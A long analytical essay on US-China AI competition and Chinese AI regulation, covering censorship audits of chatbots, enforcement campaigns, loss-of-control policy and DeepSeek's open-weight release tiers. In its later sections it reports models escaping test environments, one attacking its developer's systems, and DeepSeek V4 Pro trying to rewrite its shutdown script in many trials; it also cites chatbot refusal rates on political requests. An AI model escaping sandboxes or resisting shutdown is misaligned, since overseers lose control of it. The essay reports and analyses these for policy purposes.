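This history shows that people with something to gain have promoted the idea of a race, but they could still be right about it. Much of the evidence also comes from a small group of people. Transformer's article draws heavily on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who is the best-known academic critic of the race story, so the two are not independent sources. US administrations have also used the story to support very different policies. President Biden's officials worried about China and made developers report their safety tests, while President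 Trump cited the same rival when he revoked that requirement. If competition set tight limits on regulation, the two presidents would have had less room to disagree.

In the race model, each side acts on how large it thinks the lead and the enmity are, so a false belief can still have real effects. An American government that wrongly believed China was a month behind would cut as many corners as one that was right. Similarly, the Air Force's mistake about Soviet missiles led the United States to build missiles of its own. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and Transformer warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

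### Different goals

The race model assumes that both sides have the same goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, deny that China is racing to AGI. They say the government wants AI to raise productivity and reduce the economy's dependence on cheap exports, and that most policy advisers doubt AGI is close.

China's plans support those who doubt that it is racing to build AGI. The AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The technology analyst Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan argued on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology that China has a limited number of advanced chips, and that a government that wanted to concentrate them on one project would be unlikely to tell local officials across the country to put AI into hospitals and factories. Kyle Chan,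 a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was running "several different AI races", including one to make models more efficient.

If this is right, American leaders can be more cautious than they think, because China isn't trying to reach AGI first. But some Chinese developers do want AGI. Sheehan says that DeepSeek's founder believes in it much as Altman does. Sheehan also doesn't rule out a secret government project, though he thinks the evidence points against one. China's goals may also reflect its shortage of chips more than its preferences, in which case they could change as its supply improves. Putting AI into factories and hospitals also requires good models, so the two countries will compete over those even if only one of them seeks superintelligence.

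Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a race to AGI, but mainly between American companies. If so, the collective-action problem would be much easier to solve. Congress could impose the same tests on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, so that none would fall behind the others by complying, whereas no authority can make the United States and China slow down together.

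## Whether China's rules constrain companies

Sheehan wrote in June 2026 that for four years China has had the world's "most extensive and burdensome AI regulations". Angela Zhang had taken nearly the opposite view in early 2024, writing in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal official support for the industry.

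Both think the state strictly controls what chatbots may say about politics, but they disagree about how much this burdens companies. Zhang also doubts that officials will enforce the duties that protect people from companies, such as those on copyright and privacy. A duty constrains a company only if it makes the company do something it would not have done anyway, so the length of a rulebook is a poor measure of how much it constrains companies.

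### Law as a signal

Zhang borrows from the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that people follow laws not only because they fear punishment or respect authority, but also because laws show them what others want and help them coordinate, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. Zhang thinks these effects are especially strong in China, where officials and judges look to their superiors for hints. A rule signed by seven agencies is a stronger hint than a speech by one minister, because another ministry may disagree with the minister, while the seven agencies had to settle their differences before signing.

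What a law leaves out can also hint at government policy. For two decades, Chinese internet companies raised foreign money through offshore holding companies, although China restricts foreign investment in the sector. A 2015 draft law would have controlled these structures more strictly, but the final 2019 law left them out, and many investors concluded that the government would tolerate them.

Zhang interprets the 2023 rule on generative AI in the same way. Much of it repeats existing law without making anyone's rights clearer. For example, developers may not infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but the rule doesn't define what counts as infringement. She also sees the softening of the draft as a signal to investors. The local AI laws of Shenzhen and Shanghai require advance assessments of high-risk AI but don't explain how to identify it. Zhang thinks such provisions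 are mostly formalities.

She attributes this leniency partly to the state's conflicting interests. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has less reason to regulate them strictly. By March 2024, at least 17 city governments had promised AI start-ups vouchers for computing power.

Zhang's theory explains why officials would advertise a milder rule, but it is hard to show that anyone acted on the signal. If officials meant to reassure investors, the effect didn't last, since venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen sharply by the time of DeepSeek's success. The weak economy could explain that fall, and Zhang concedes that an interim rule is a weak promise. Her theory also fits 2023 better than 2026, because the rule on AI companions, which bans virtual partners for children, protects users from companies in a way the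 earlier rules seldom did.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse to answer

The speech rules are the easiest to check, because anyone can ask a chatbot about politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. Because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, they asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

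| Model | Year | Questions refused, when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

Some Chinese models also gave more false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

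Pan and Xu tested two explanations for the refusals other than deliberate censorship by the companies. The first is that Chinese models learned to refuse from text that was already censored. If so, they should refuse much less often in English. They did refuse less in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The second is that Chinese models are less capable or more cautious about everything. But on 30 less sensitive questions, their refusal rates were much closer to those of American models.

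This is good evidence that Chinese companies deliberately restrict political answers, but weaker evidence that the AI rules made them do it. Chinese internet companies had censored their users for many years before 2023, and a sensible chatbot developer would probably have blocked questions about Liu Xiaobo even without a filing procedure. ChatGLM, the only one of the four released before the 2023 rule took effect, refused the least, as we would expect if the rule mattered. But it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a causal link.

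The models are also old now. Pan and Xu queried them through APIs, so they didn't measure everything that app users experience. In manual tests, they found that Ernie Bot's app could erase a whole conversation after a forbidden question.

Newer audits suggest that refusals are becoming a less reliable measure of control. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that Chinese models that interpret images increasingly give the state's version instead of declining to answer. The political scientist Solomon Messing compared nine current models and ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. In the English answers he checked, it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

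The filing tests may encourage developers to train their models to give acceptable answers instead of refusing, since a model that refuses too many legitimate questions fails. A fall in refusals could therefore mean either that censorship has relaxed or that companies have become better at censoring.

### State media in American models

A model's answers can also favour the Chinese government without any company or regulator intending it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or had circulated through an official study app. They searched for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders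 and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them just by excluding those sites.

Waight and her colleagues further trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on such text to see how its answers would change. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, the model called China a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

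The same study found signs of this influence in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to Beijing 75% of the time. When another model did the judging, the figures were 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Across 37 other countries, models' answers tended to be more favourable to a government in its own language if the country had little press freedom. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests on current models and got similar results.

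OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues can't prove that state media caused the difference in those companies' models. The difference may also arise because ordinary Chinese writers describe their government more favorably than foreigners do. But the retraining experiment shows that state media could have this effect, and in Llama's case no Chinese official was involved.

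A pro-government slant is therefore poor evidence that China's AI rules work. Refusals are better evidence, because the GPT models were probably trained on much of the same text and still answered nearly all of Pan and Xu's questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek was more biased towards Beijing's position on Taiwan in English than in Chinese, the reverse of what training data alone would predict. This may be another sign of deliberate tuning, though the paper describes its suggestion of intentional propaganda training as speculative.

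AI models can refuse political requests without a regulator requiring it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models from American companies and DeepSeek. The researchers made the requests from Australia, where Chinese speech law doesn't apply. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% for five freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump.

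### Campaigns and penalties

The CAC publicises its enforcement mainly through campaigns. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) called the February action in the table the first major labelling enforcement the regulator had disclosed. It came five months after the labelling rule took effect. A broader campaign began in April. Its first phase covered unregistered models, weak security checks and missing labels, according to *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026). The second focused on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (Xinhua, 2026). *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (香港中通社, 2026) gives separate figures for the two phases.

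| 2026 action | Websites, apps and other AI products | Items of content removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, February | Not reported | 543,000 | Over 13,000 |
| April campaign, first phase | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| April campaign, second phase, to 2 September | Over 2,400 | 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

The campaign's first phase removed 14,000 products, more than six times the 2,200 services that had filed or registered by the end of October. The comparison is rough, because the removed products included websites and agents, and some had broken other rules. But it suggests that many small operators ignored the rules until the campaign reached them.

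Most of the other figures count posts and accounts, so they measure pressure on users and platforms more than on the companies that build models. The police also pursue individuals, and in August they publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several involving AI, such as fake videos of car crashes. Most of those involved received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

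Regulators have so far punished large companies lightly. When the CAC found in April that ByteDance's CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina had broken the labelling rules, it told local regulators to summon the operators, order corrections, issue warnings and hold the responsible staff to account. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) mentions no fine. Smaller apps can face harsher penalties. MLex reports that regulators have removed some from app stores or shut them down for missing labels.

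A warning may still frighten ByteDance more than a similar letter would frighten an American company. Its managers remember what happened to Alibaba, and they can't rely on a court to stop the regulator from going further. This makes it hard to judge deterrence from the size of the penalties. The number of removals doesn't measure compliance either. Removing 5.61 million items would be impressive if six million were unlawful, but much less so if a billion were. Officials running a campaign also have a reason to report large numbers.

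### What companies changed

The regulator does report some changes inside companies. During a 2025 campaign, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its filters for political and pornographic content, according to CAC reports that Pan and Xu cite. In 2026 DeepSeek added checks for tampered training data, and Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI services had registered and labelled their output. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu tightened their review of their chatbots' training data and output.

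All of this comes from the CAC, which wants its campaign to look successful. The app-store checks are probably the most important change, because a developer that hasn't filed may lose access to customers even if the CAC never notices it.

Before launch, the rules constrain companies mainly by delaying them, as Sheehan describes for some companies. Zhang points out that 11 others, including Baidu and SenseTime, won approval on 31 August 2023, just two weeks after the rule took effect. Both accounts can be true, because the CAC had good reason to deal with Baidu quickly, while a start-up with six months of money left could have gone bankrupt waiting for approval.

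In January 2024 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that Chinese companies had introduced 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval. This could mean that the CAC was holding back the other 200 or so, which would support Sheehan. Zhang takes it as evidence of a gap in the rules, because models that the public can't use don't need approval. Without knowing how many of the unapproved models' developers had applied, we can't tell how many models the CAC was delaying.

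The exemption is important to Zhang's argument because a company that finds the filing tests too expensive can sell its model to factories or banks instead. The rule would then change the company's customers without making the model safer. The ethics rules of March 2026 narrow this gap for some projects, but they rely heavily on companies' own committees.

China's rules also benefit Chinese companies by limiting foreign competition. In February 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. That summer, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store. These measures restricted Tencent and Ant, but they protected Baidu from its strongest foreign competitor while it was preparing its own chatbot. A company might reasonably accept several months of paperwork if the rules also keep OpenAI out of its market.

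### What claimants have won

Zhang considers Chinese courts lenient as well. Her main example is the Beijing Internet Court's decision in November 2023 that a user could own the copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The presiding judge said in an interview that recognising such rights would encourage people to create with AI. But the case was between two users, so it shows that the court favoured the use of AI, not that it was lenient towards developers.

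Zhang also wrote that nobody had yet used the new AI laws to hold a Chinese AI company liable for infringement, but this was already out of date. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found a company liable because its image service had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court relied partly on the 2023 rule, noting that the service had no proper way for people to complain and didn't warn users about infringement. It awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ordered two companies to pay a voice actor 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, for using her recordings to make an AI copy of her voice without permission.

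Claimants can win, and the duties in the 2023 rule can help them. But the damages in these cases are tiny for a large developer, and the man who sued over a wrong university address got nothing. An order to stop generating a character or a voice may cost a company more, since it then has to filter every user's requests. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 should make such claims more predictable, though it is too recent to have changed much.

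### Which duties bind

The duties on political speech constrain companies most clearly. Chinese companies spend money to make their chatbots less informative, and few would do so if the state didn't care. The filing requirement constrains any established company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, though less than it did in 2023. The labelling rules have begun to constrain the large platforms, which now look for unlabelled content because the CAC penalises them when they miss it.

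There is much less evidence that the duties on copyright, discrimination, privacy and the accuracy of ordinary answers constrain companies. Penalties for breaking them are rare or small, and companies can often comply by writing a policy. Sheehan is therefore right that the rules burden companies, at least those that serve the public, and Zhang is mostly right that the rules do little to protect people from those companies. But the exceptions are growing, and protections for children are the clearest example.

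Better data could settle many of the remaining questions. The CAC could publish when each company applied, how long it waited and how many applications failed, which would show whether Robin Li's 200 models were waiting for approval. It could also list fines by company and violation. Researchers could test labelling without the CAC's help by uploading 1,000 AI-generated videos to Douyin and counting how many the platform labelled.

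To separate the effect of the AI rules from that of older censorship, researchers would need to test the same chatbot before and after filing. They could also compare a company's domestic chatbot with one it offers only abroad, which the filing rules don't cover. If both ran on the same model and only the domestic one refused to discuss Liu Xiaobo, training data couldn't explain the difference.

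## Whether China regulates catastrophic risks as well as speech

Before a Chinese company opens a chatbot to the public, it must test whether the chatbot will produce content the party forbids. No binding rule specifically requires it to test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power station, or whether the model can escape its operators' control. Still, Chinese officials have written about keeping AI under human control since 2021, and in December 2026 DeepSeek announced that it might withhold the weights of its most capable models. Observers disagree about whether these statements are early steps toward regulation or a substitute for it.

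### How loss of control entered official documents

Scientists were the first to raise catastrophic risks. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people. Gao and colleagues argued that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". According to *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), Gao is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. Senior academics also have more say over AI policy in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate.

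In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Xi Jinping used nearly the same words in October 2023 in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for other governments. The phrase is ambiguous because party leaders had called for "controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant that China should control its own technology.

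A party document from July 2024 is better evidence of concern about catastrophe. The Third Plenum, a meeting at which party leaders set economic and social policy for several years, called for a system to oversee AI safety. Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", Sheehan looked at where the clause appears. It is in a passage on threats to the public, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content has a separate section. The leaders therefore probably had large accidents or attacks in mind. But the official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, not loss of control.

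Two months later TC260, the committee responsible for the CAC's technical standards, issued its AI Safety Governance Framework at a national cybersecurity event, as Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) reported. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this was the first official Chinese document to explicitly describe a loss-of-control scenario. TC260 wrote that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control.

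The second version of the framework, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also introduced a way of grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also noticed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival. It is striking that the CAC, which also regulates headlines, published this, though it was Wang's interpretation and not a rule.

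There may also be a third version, dated 14 September 2026, with more on AI agents and robots. The evidence for it is poor. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) reproduces ChatGPT's description of it, and chatbots sometimes invent documents.

In July 2026 Xi gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He repeated that AI should always remain under human control and asked the authorities to watch both its "intrinsic" and its "derivative" risks. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke thinks this resembles the Western distinction between an AI system that pursues the wrong goals and a person who misuses one. Paul Triolo, another contributor, heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". In November the NDRC promised safety standards for AI's whole life cycle.

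| Document | What it adds on catastrophic risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | A call for AI safety oversight | None as law, but officials are expected to carry it out |
| TC260 framework, September 2024 | A loss-of-control scenario | None; guidance |
| TC260 framework, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence; abuse of open-source models | None; guidance |
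| Opinions on agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk | None; policy |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Human control as a priority of the top leader | None, but a strong signal |
| Life-cycle standards, promised November 2026 | Not yet known | None until issued, and then only if mandatory or cited in a binding rule |

A Chinese official who ignores a plenum decision or a speech by Xi takes a bigger career risk than one who ignores a technical guideline. But an instruction to keep AI under human control doesn't specify how, so one ministry might respond by requiring tests and another by holding a conference.

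### What a developer must do in China, Europe and California

Checking who is required to carry out four ordinary safety measures makes it easier to judge whether these warnings have become rules.

| Measure | China | European Union, models with systemic risk | California, S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests for dangerous capabilities** | Recommended in general terms; the filing tests are mostly about content | Required | Required, against thresholds the company chooses |
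| **Incident reports** | Cybersecurity incidents within hours; no separate duty for a model that behaves dangerously | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| **Security of model weights** | General cybersecurity law | Required | The company must publish its precautions for unreleased weights |
| **Outside evaluation** | Optional for safety tests; expert ethics review for some projects | Required by the code, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any |

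China's rules come closest to the others' on incident reporting, and its deadlines for reporting cyberattacks are the shortest of the three. But those deadlines were written for companies whose networks are attacked, not for AI developers whose models carry out an attack. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions on a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. If this had happened in Moonshot's own laboratory and damaged nobody's network, it is hard to see which Chinese rule would have required the company to report it.

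The European and Californian duties have gaps of their own. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample safety plan from the American evaluator METR, explains that the EU's code calls for developers to encrypt their weights and guard against theft by employees only if the model is at least as capable as some model that anyone can already download. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) itself says that signing it does not prove that a company has obeyed the law. In all three places the company does most of the testing, but large developers in the EU and California must look for catastrophic capabilities and tell an official what they find, while in China looking is voluntary.

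A project the industry ministry began in July 2026 suggests that this won't change quickly. One of its research centres invited companies to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI, saying that existing ones could not meet the country's needs. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing standard, so the ministry has probably reused that standard's list. Hacking, weapons and loss of control are not among the six headings, though tests of value alignment or robustness might partly cover them.

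### What companies have promised

The companies have promised more than the law requires. In May 2024 Zhipu, now Z.ai, became the first Chinese developer to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

That December, more than a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set of commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment described the following month. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find faults, protect data and support research on frontier safety, but they did not promise to hold back a dangerous model. There is also little sign that they did the research, at least at first. Most Chinese technical work on frontier safety came from universities,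 and Sheehan found in 2024 that the leading companies had published little.

DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December 2026, is far more specific. It opens with the observation that frontier models may already be capable of causing systemic harm, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) explains that a model that can deceive people but seldom tries to is less worrying than one that does so readily.

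DeepSeek will approve the release of weights separately from the launch of its app, because the filters that run on its servers do not travel with a download. It will therefore test every model without those filters before publishing the weights. For each of the four risks, it then compares the model with two others, the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones:

- **L1: weaker than the best open-weight model.** DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard checks.
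- **L2: at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones.** DeepSeek must reduce the risks, consider releasing the weights in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3: level with the leading closed models or ahead of them.** The committee can approve publication only if the remaining risk is clearly below the company's red lines. Otherwise DeepSeek can delay the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability.

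Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. (These numbers are invented, since DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed scores.) A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, even though its hacking ability hasn't changed.

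One sensible argument for this is that criminals who can download Moonshot's model gain little from a weaker one, so withholding the weaker one protects few people. But if every developer used the same rule, each approved L2 release would raise the baseline for the others, and the best open-weight model could become very dangerous through small, individually reasonable steps. The strictest tier may also matter little for now, because a company as far behind the frontier as DeepSeek will seldom match the leading closed models, except perhaps in one of the four areas.

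DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and from teams such as safety, law and product, and it can invite outsiders. The company also keeps the people who evaluate models separate from those who release them. Still, DeepSeek decides where its red lines are, whether a model has crossed them, and how much of its reasoning to publish. It will add a short statement on risks to the description of each new model, but ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that it has not promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable ones. 刘 doubts, reasonably, whether such promises will hold when safety and profit conflict.

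One outside check on DeepSeek was more demanding than Chinese law requires. A week before the policy appeared, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid for it, but Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two sides agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. According to ChinaTechNews, the evaluation found that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the server's filters and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters.

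The evaluation has two weaknesses. First, the "0813" in the model's name suggests a version from 13 August. If so, the results came out more than three months after people could use it. Second, DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Concordia helped write the standard it applied.

### Open weights

Chinese law barely addresses the publication of model weights. The filing rules cover services that the Chinese public can use, and it is unclear whether a file on a foreign website counts as a service in China. The tests required for filing are also run on a chatbot with its filters on. A developer could therefore pass every test and then publish the model without the filters that helped it pass.

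Openness lets outsiders check a model whether or not its developer agrees, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It can also help people defend against cyberattacks. The Straits Times reported that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the platform used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

Some Chinese developers now restrict what the public can do with their models. MiniMax said in December that its new model, M4, had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, broken published encryption schemes, escaped a test environment and attacked the company's own systems. The company restricted some of these capabilities in the public version and offered them only to a few approved research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026),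 an article in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly also added restrictions against misuse.

Commercial interests, as well as safety, could explain such decisions. A company can earn more from a model that customers have to rent, and the heads of several laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the report from Shanghai, that Alibaba had closed some of its models for commercial reasons. Calling a model dangerously good at hacking also advertises it. The state may also want to keep a valuable technology away from foreigners. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering export controls on the most advanced models, though the laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights. Export controls could still leave a dangerous model available to everyone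 in China.

### The case that concern is becoming regulation

Chinese rules often begin as documents without legal force. For example, the standard companies use to prepare for filing began as TC260 guidance. Labelling AI-generated content took over four years to become a duty that the CAC seriously enforces. On that timetable, a 2024 warning about loss of control would not have become a binding rule by now, even if officials took it completely seriously.

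China also has the people who would write and carry out such rules. Triolo describes a network of organisations with different jobs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds frontier models and runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. Tsinghua University works on international standards for evaluation, and an institute in Beijing under the scientist Zeng Yi studies which catastrophic risks to test for. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, links several of these organisations and represents them abroad. Triolo thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been wrong to look for a single institute.

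The party also has selfish reasons to worry. It has spent decades making sure that no organisation in China can act independently of it, so its leaders need little persuading from foreigners that an AI system beyond anyone's control would be bad. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Officials who fear American models may not want to restrain Chinese ones, but once they accept that a model can shut down a power grid, they have a reason to ask what MiniMax's models can do.

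Loke expects the government to treat open-weight models much as it treated chatbots in 2023, with narrow prohibitions and room to experiment. She thinks tiers of risk, tests before release and monitoring afterwards are likely to be discussed. DeepSeek's policy contains the first two. The company, which Graylin says is now partly state-owned, may therefore know more than outsiders about what regulators will ask for.

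### The case that the documents are mostly for show

TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), according to its English edition, to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin 2025), an article in an official science newspaper, also ties this version closely to the initiative. China wants a say in global rules, and a government that never mentions catastrophic risk would be easy to leave out of the meetings where those rules are written. The law firm Haynes Boone told its clients in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* that the framework was helpful but non-binding.

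The CAC also has a domestic motive. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. The agency is losing influence to the NDRC, and it might well publish a document about human survival to show that it is still relevant.

Graylin's conversations in Shanghai, at the conference where Xi gave his speech, support the sceptics. People close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. They paid little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. Developers saw safety as following government rules, which they already found burdensome, and gave little priority to loss of control.

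Triolo attended the same conference and came away much more hopeful than Graylin. Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because Triolo writes mainly about research institutes and Graylin about regulators and companies. Triolo also concedes that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to anyone else's model before release, or that its findings affect whether the CAC accepts a filing. The laboratory also competes with the companies it would have to judge. China's association for AI safety is a network of institutions, not a regulator.

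The sceptics are right about the law as it stood in December 2026. The Third Plenum clause is harder for them to explain because party leaders wrote it to direct their own officials. The decisions by DeepSeek and MiniMax, which came after Graylin's visit, are also harder to explain. If those companies are following the state's priorities, the priorities seem to have widened. But the companies may be acting on their own, in which case they could abandon their caution when a competitor publishes something better.

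### Events that would distinguish the two views

We would learn almost nothing from another speech about human control, a fourth framework, or a ban on exporting advanced models, because both sides expect them. More useful evidence would come from documents and decisions that require somebody to give something up.

The NDRC's life-cycle standards are the next test of the sceptics' view. If the standards are mandatory and make developers test for hacking and weapons risks before releasing a model, the sceptics will have been wrong about where policy was going. Recommended standards about biased training data would be consistent with their view. The next revision of the filing standard is a similar but smaller test. Officials could add a separate pass mark for questions about weapons, so that a company couldn't offset instructions for making nerve gas with good answers about history.

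A draft AI law would show whether lawmakers intend to regulate models based on their capabilities, including models a company uses only internally, or to keep regulating services based on the content they give the public. It would also show whether any state body could demand access to a model before its release. In 2024, Sheehan suggested watching for a new institution or for rules that used the existing laboratories' evaluations. More than two years later, the institutions have grown but still can't require anyone to submit to a test.

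Enforcement would be the most convincing evidence that China regulates catastrophic risks as well as speech. The CAC has publicly criticised companies for missing labels, and it could as easily criticise a company for releasing a model without checking whether the model could design a virus. If it delayed a popular chatbot because that check was missing, even though the chatbot's political answers were faultless, it would be hard to argue that Chinese regulators care only about speech.

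For the companies, the test will come when DeepSeek builds a model that reaches L3 on one of its four risks while Moonshot or Alibaba is about to publish something similar. Withholding the weights would mean giving up downloads, publicity and perhaps DeepSeek's reputation as the champion of open models. If DeepSeek withheld them anyway and published its reasons, its policy would have constrained it. If the committee approved the release and kept the analysis private, outsiders could not tell whether it had weighed the risks carefully or done what suited the company.

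## Whether regulation costs a country its lead, and whether rivalry weakens rules

If DeepSeek withheld a model and Moonshot published a similar one, DeepSeek would lose users. Governments similarly fear that caution would let rival countries get ahead. American opponents of AI rules say that regulation would slow companies down and give China the lead. Scholars of rivalry make a separate claim, that governments weaken rules because they fear such a slowdown.

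The claim about governments can be true even if the claim about companies is false. A minister who believes a testing law would delay every model by a year will probably oppose it, even if the real delay would be a week.

### China's catch-up

Sheehan offers China as a counterexample to the claim about companies. When the generative AI rule took effect in mid-2023, China's best models were far behind the American ones and seemed likely to fall further behind. But they closed most of the gap, under testing requirements that Sheehan considers far more burdensome than anything in Trump's order. In early 2025 DeepSeek's V3 model wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology shares. Sheehan argues that a country can regulate AI and still compete, without claiming that regulation caused any of these developments.

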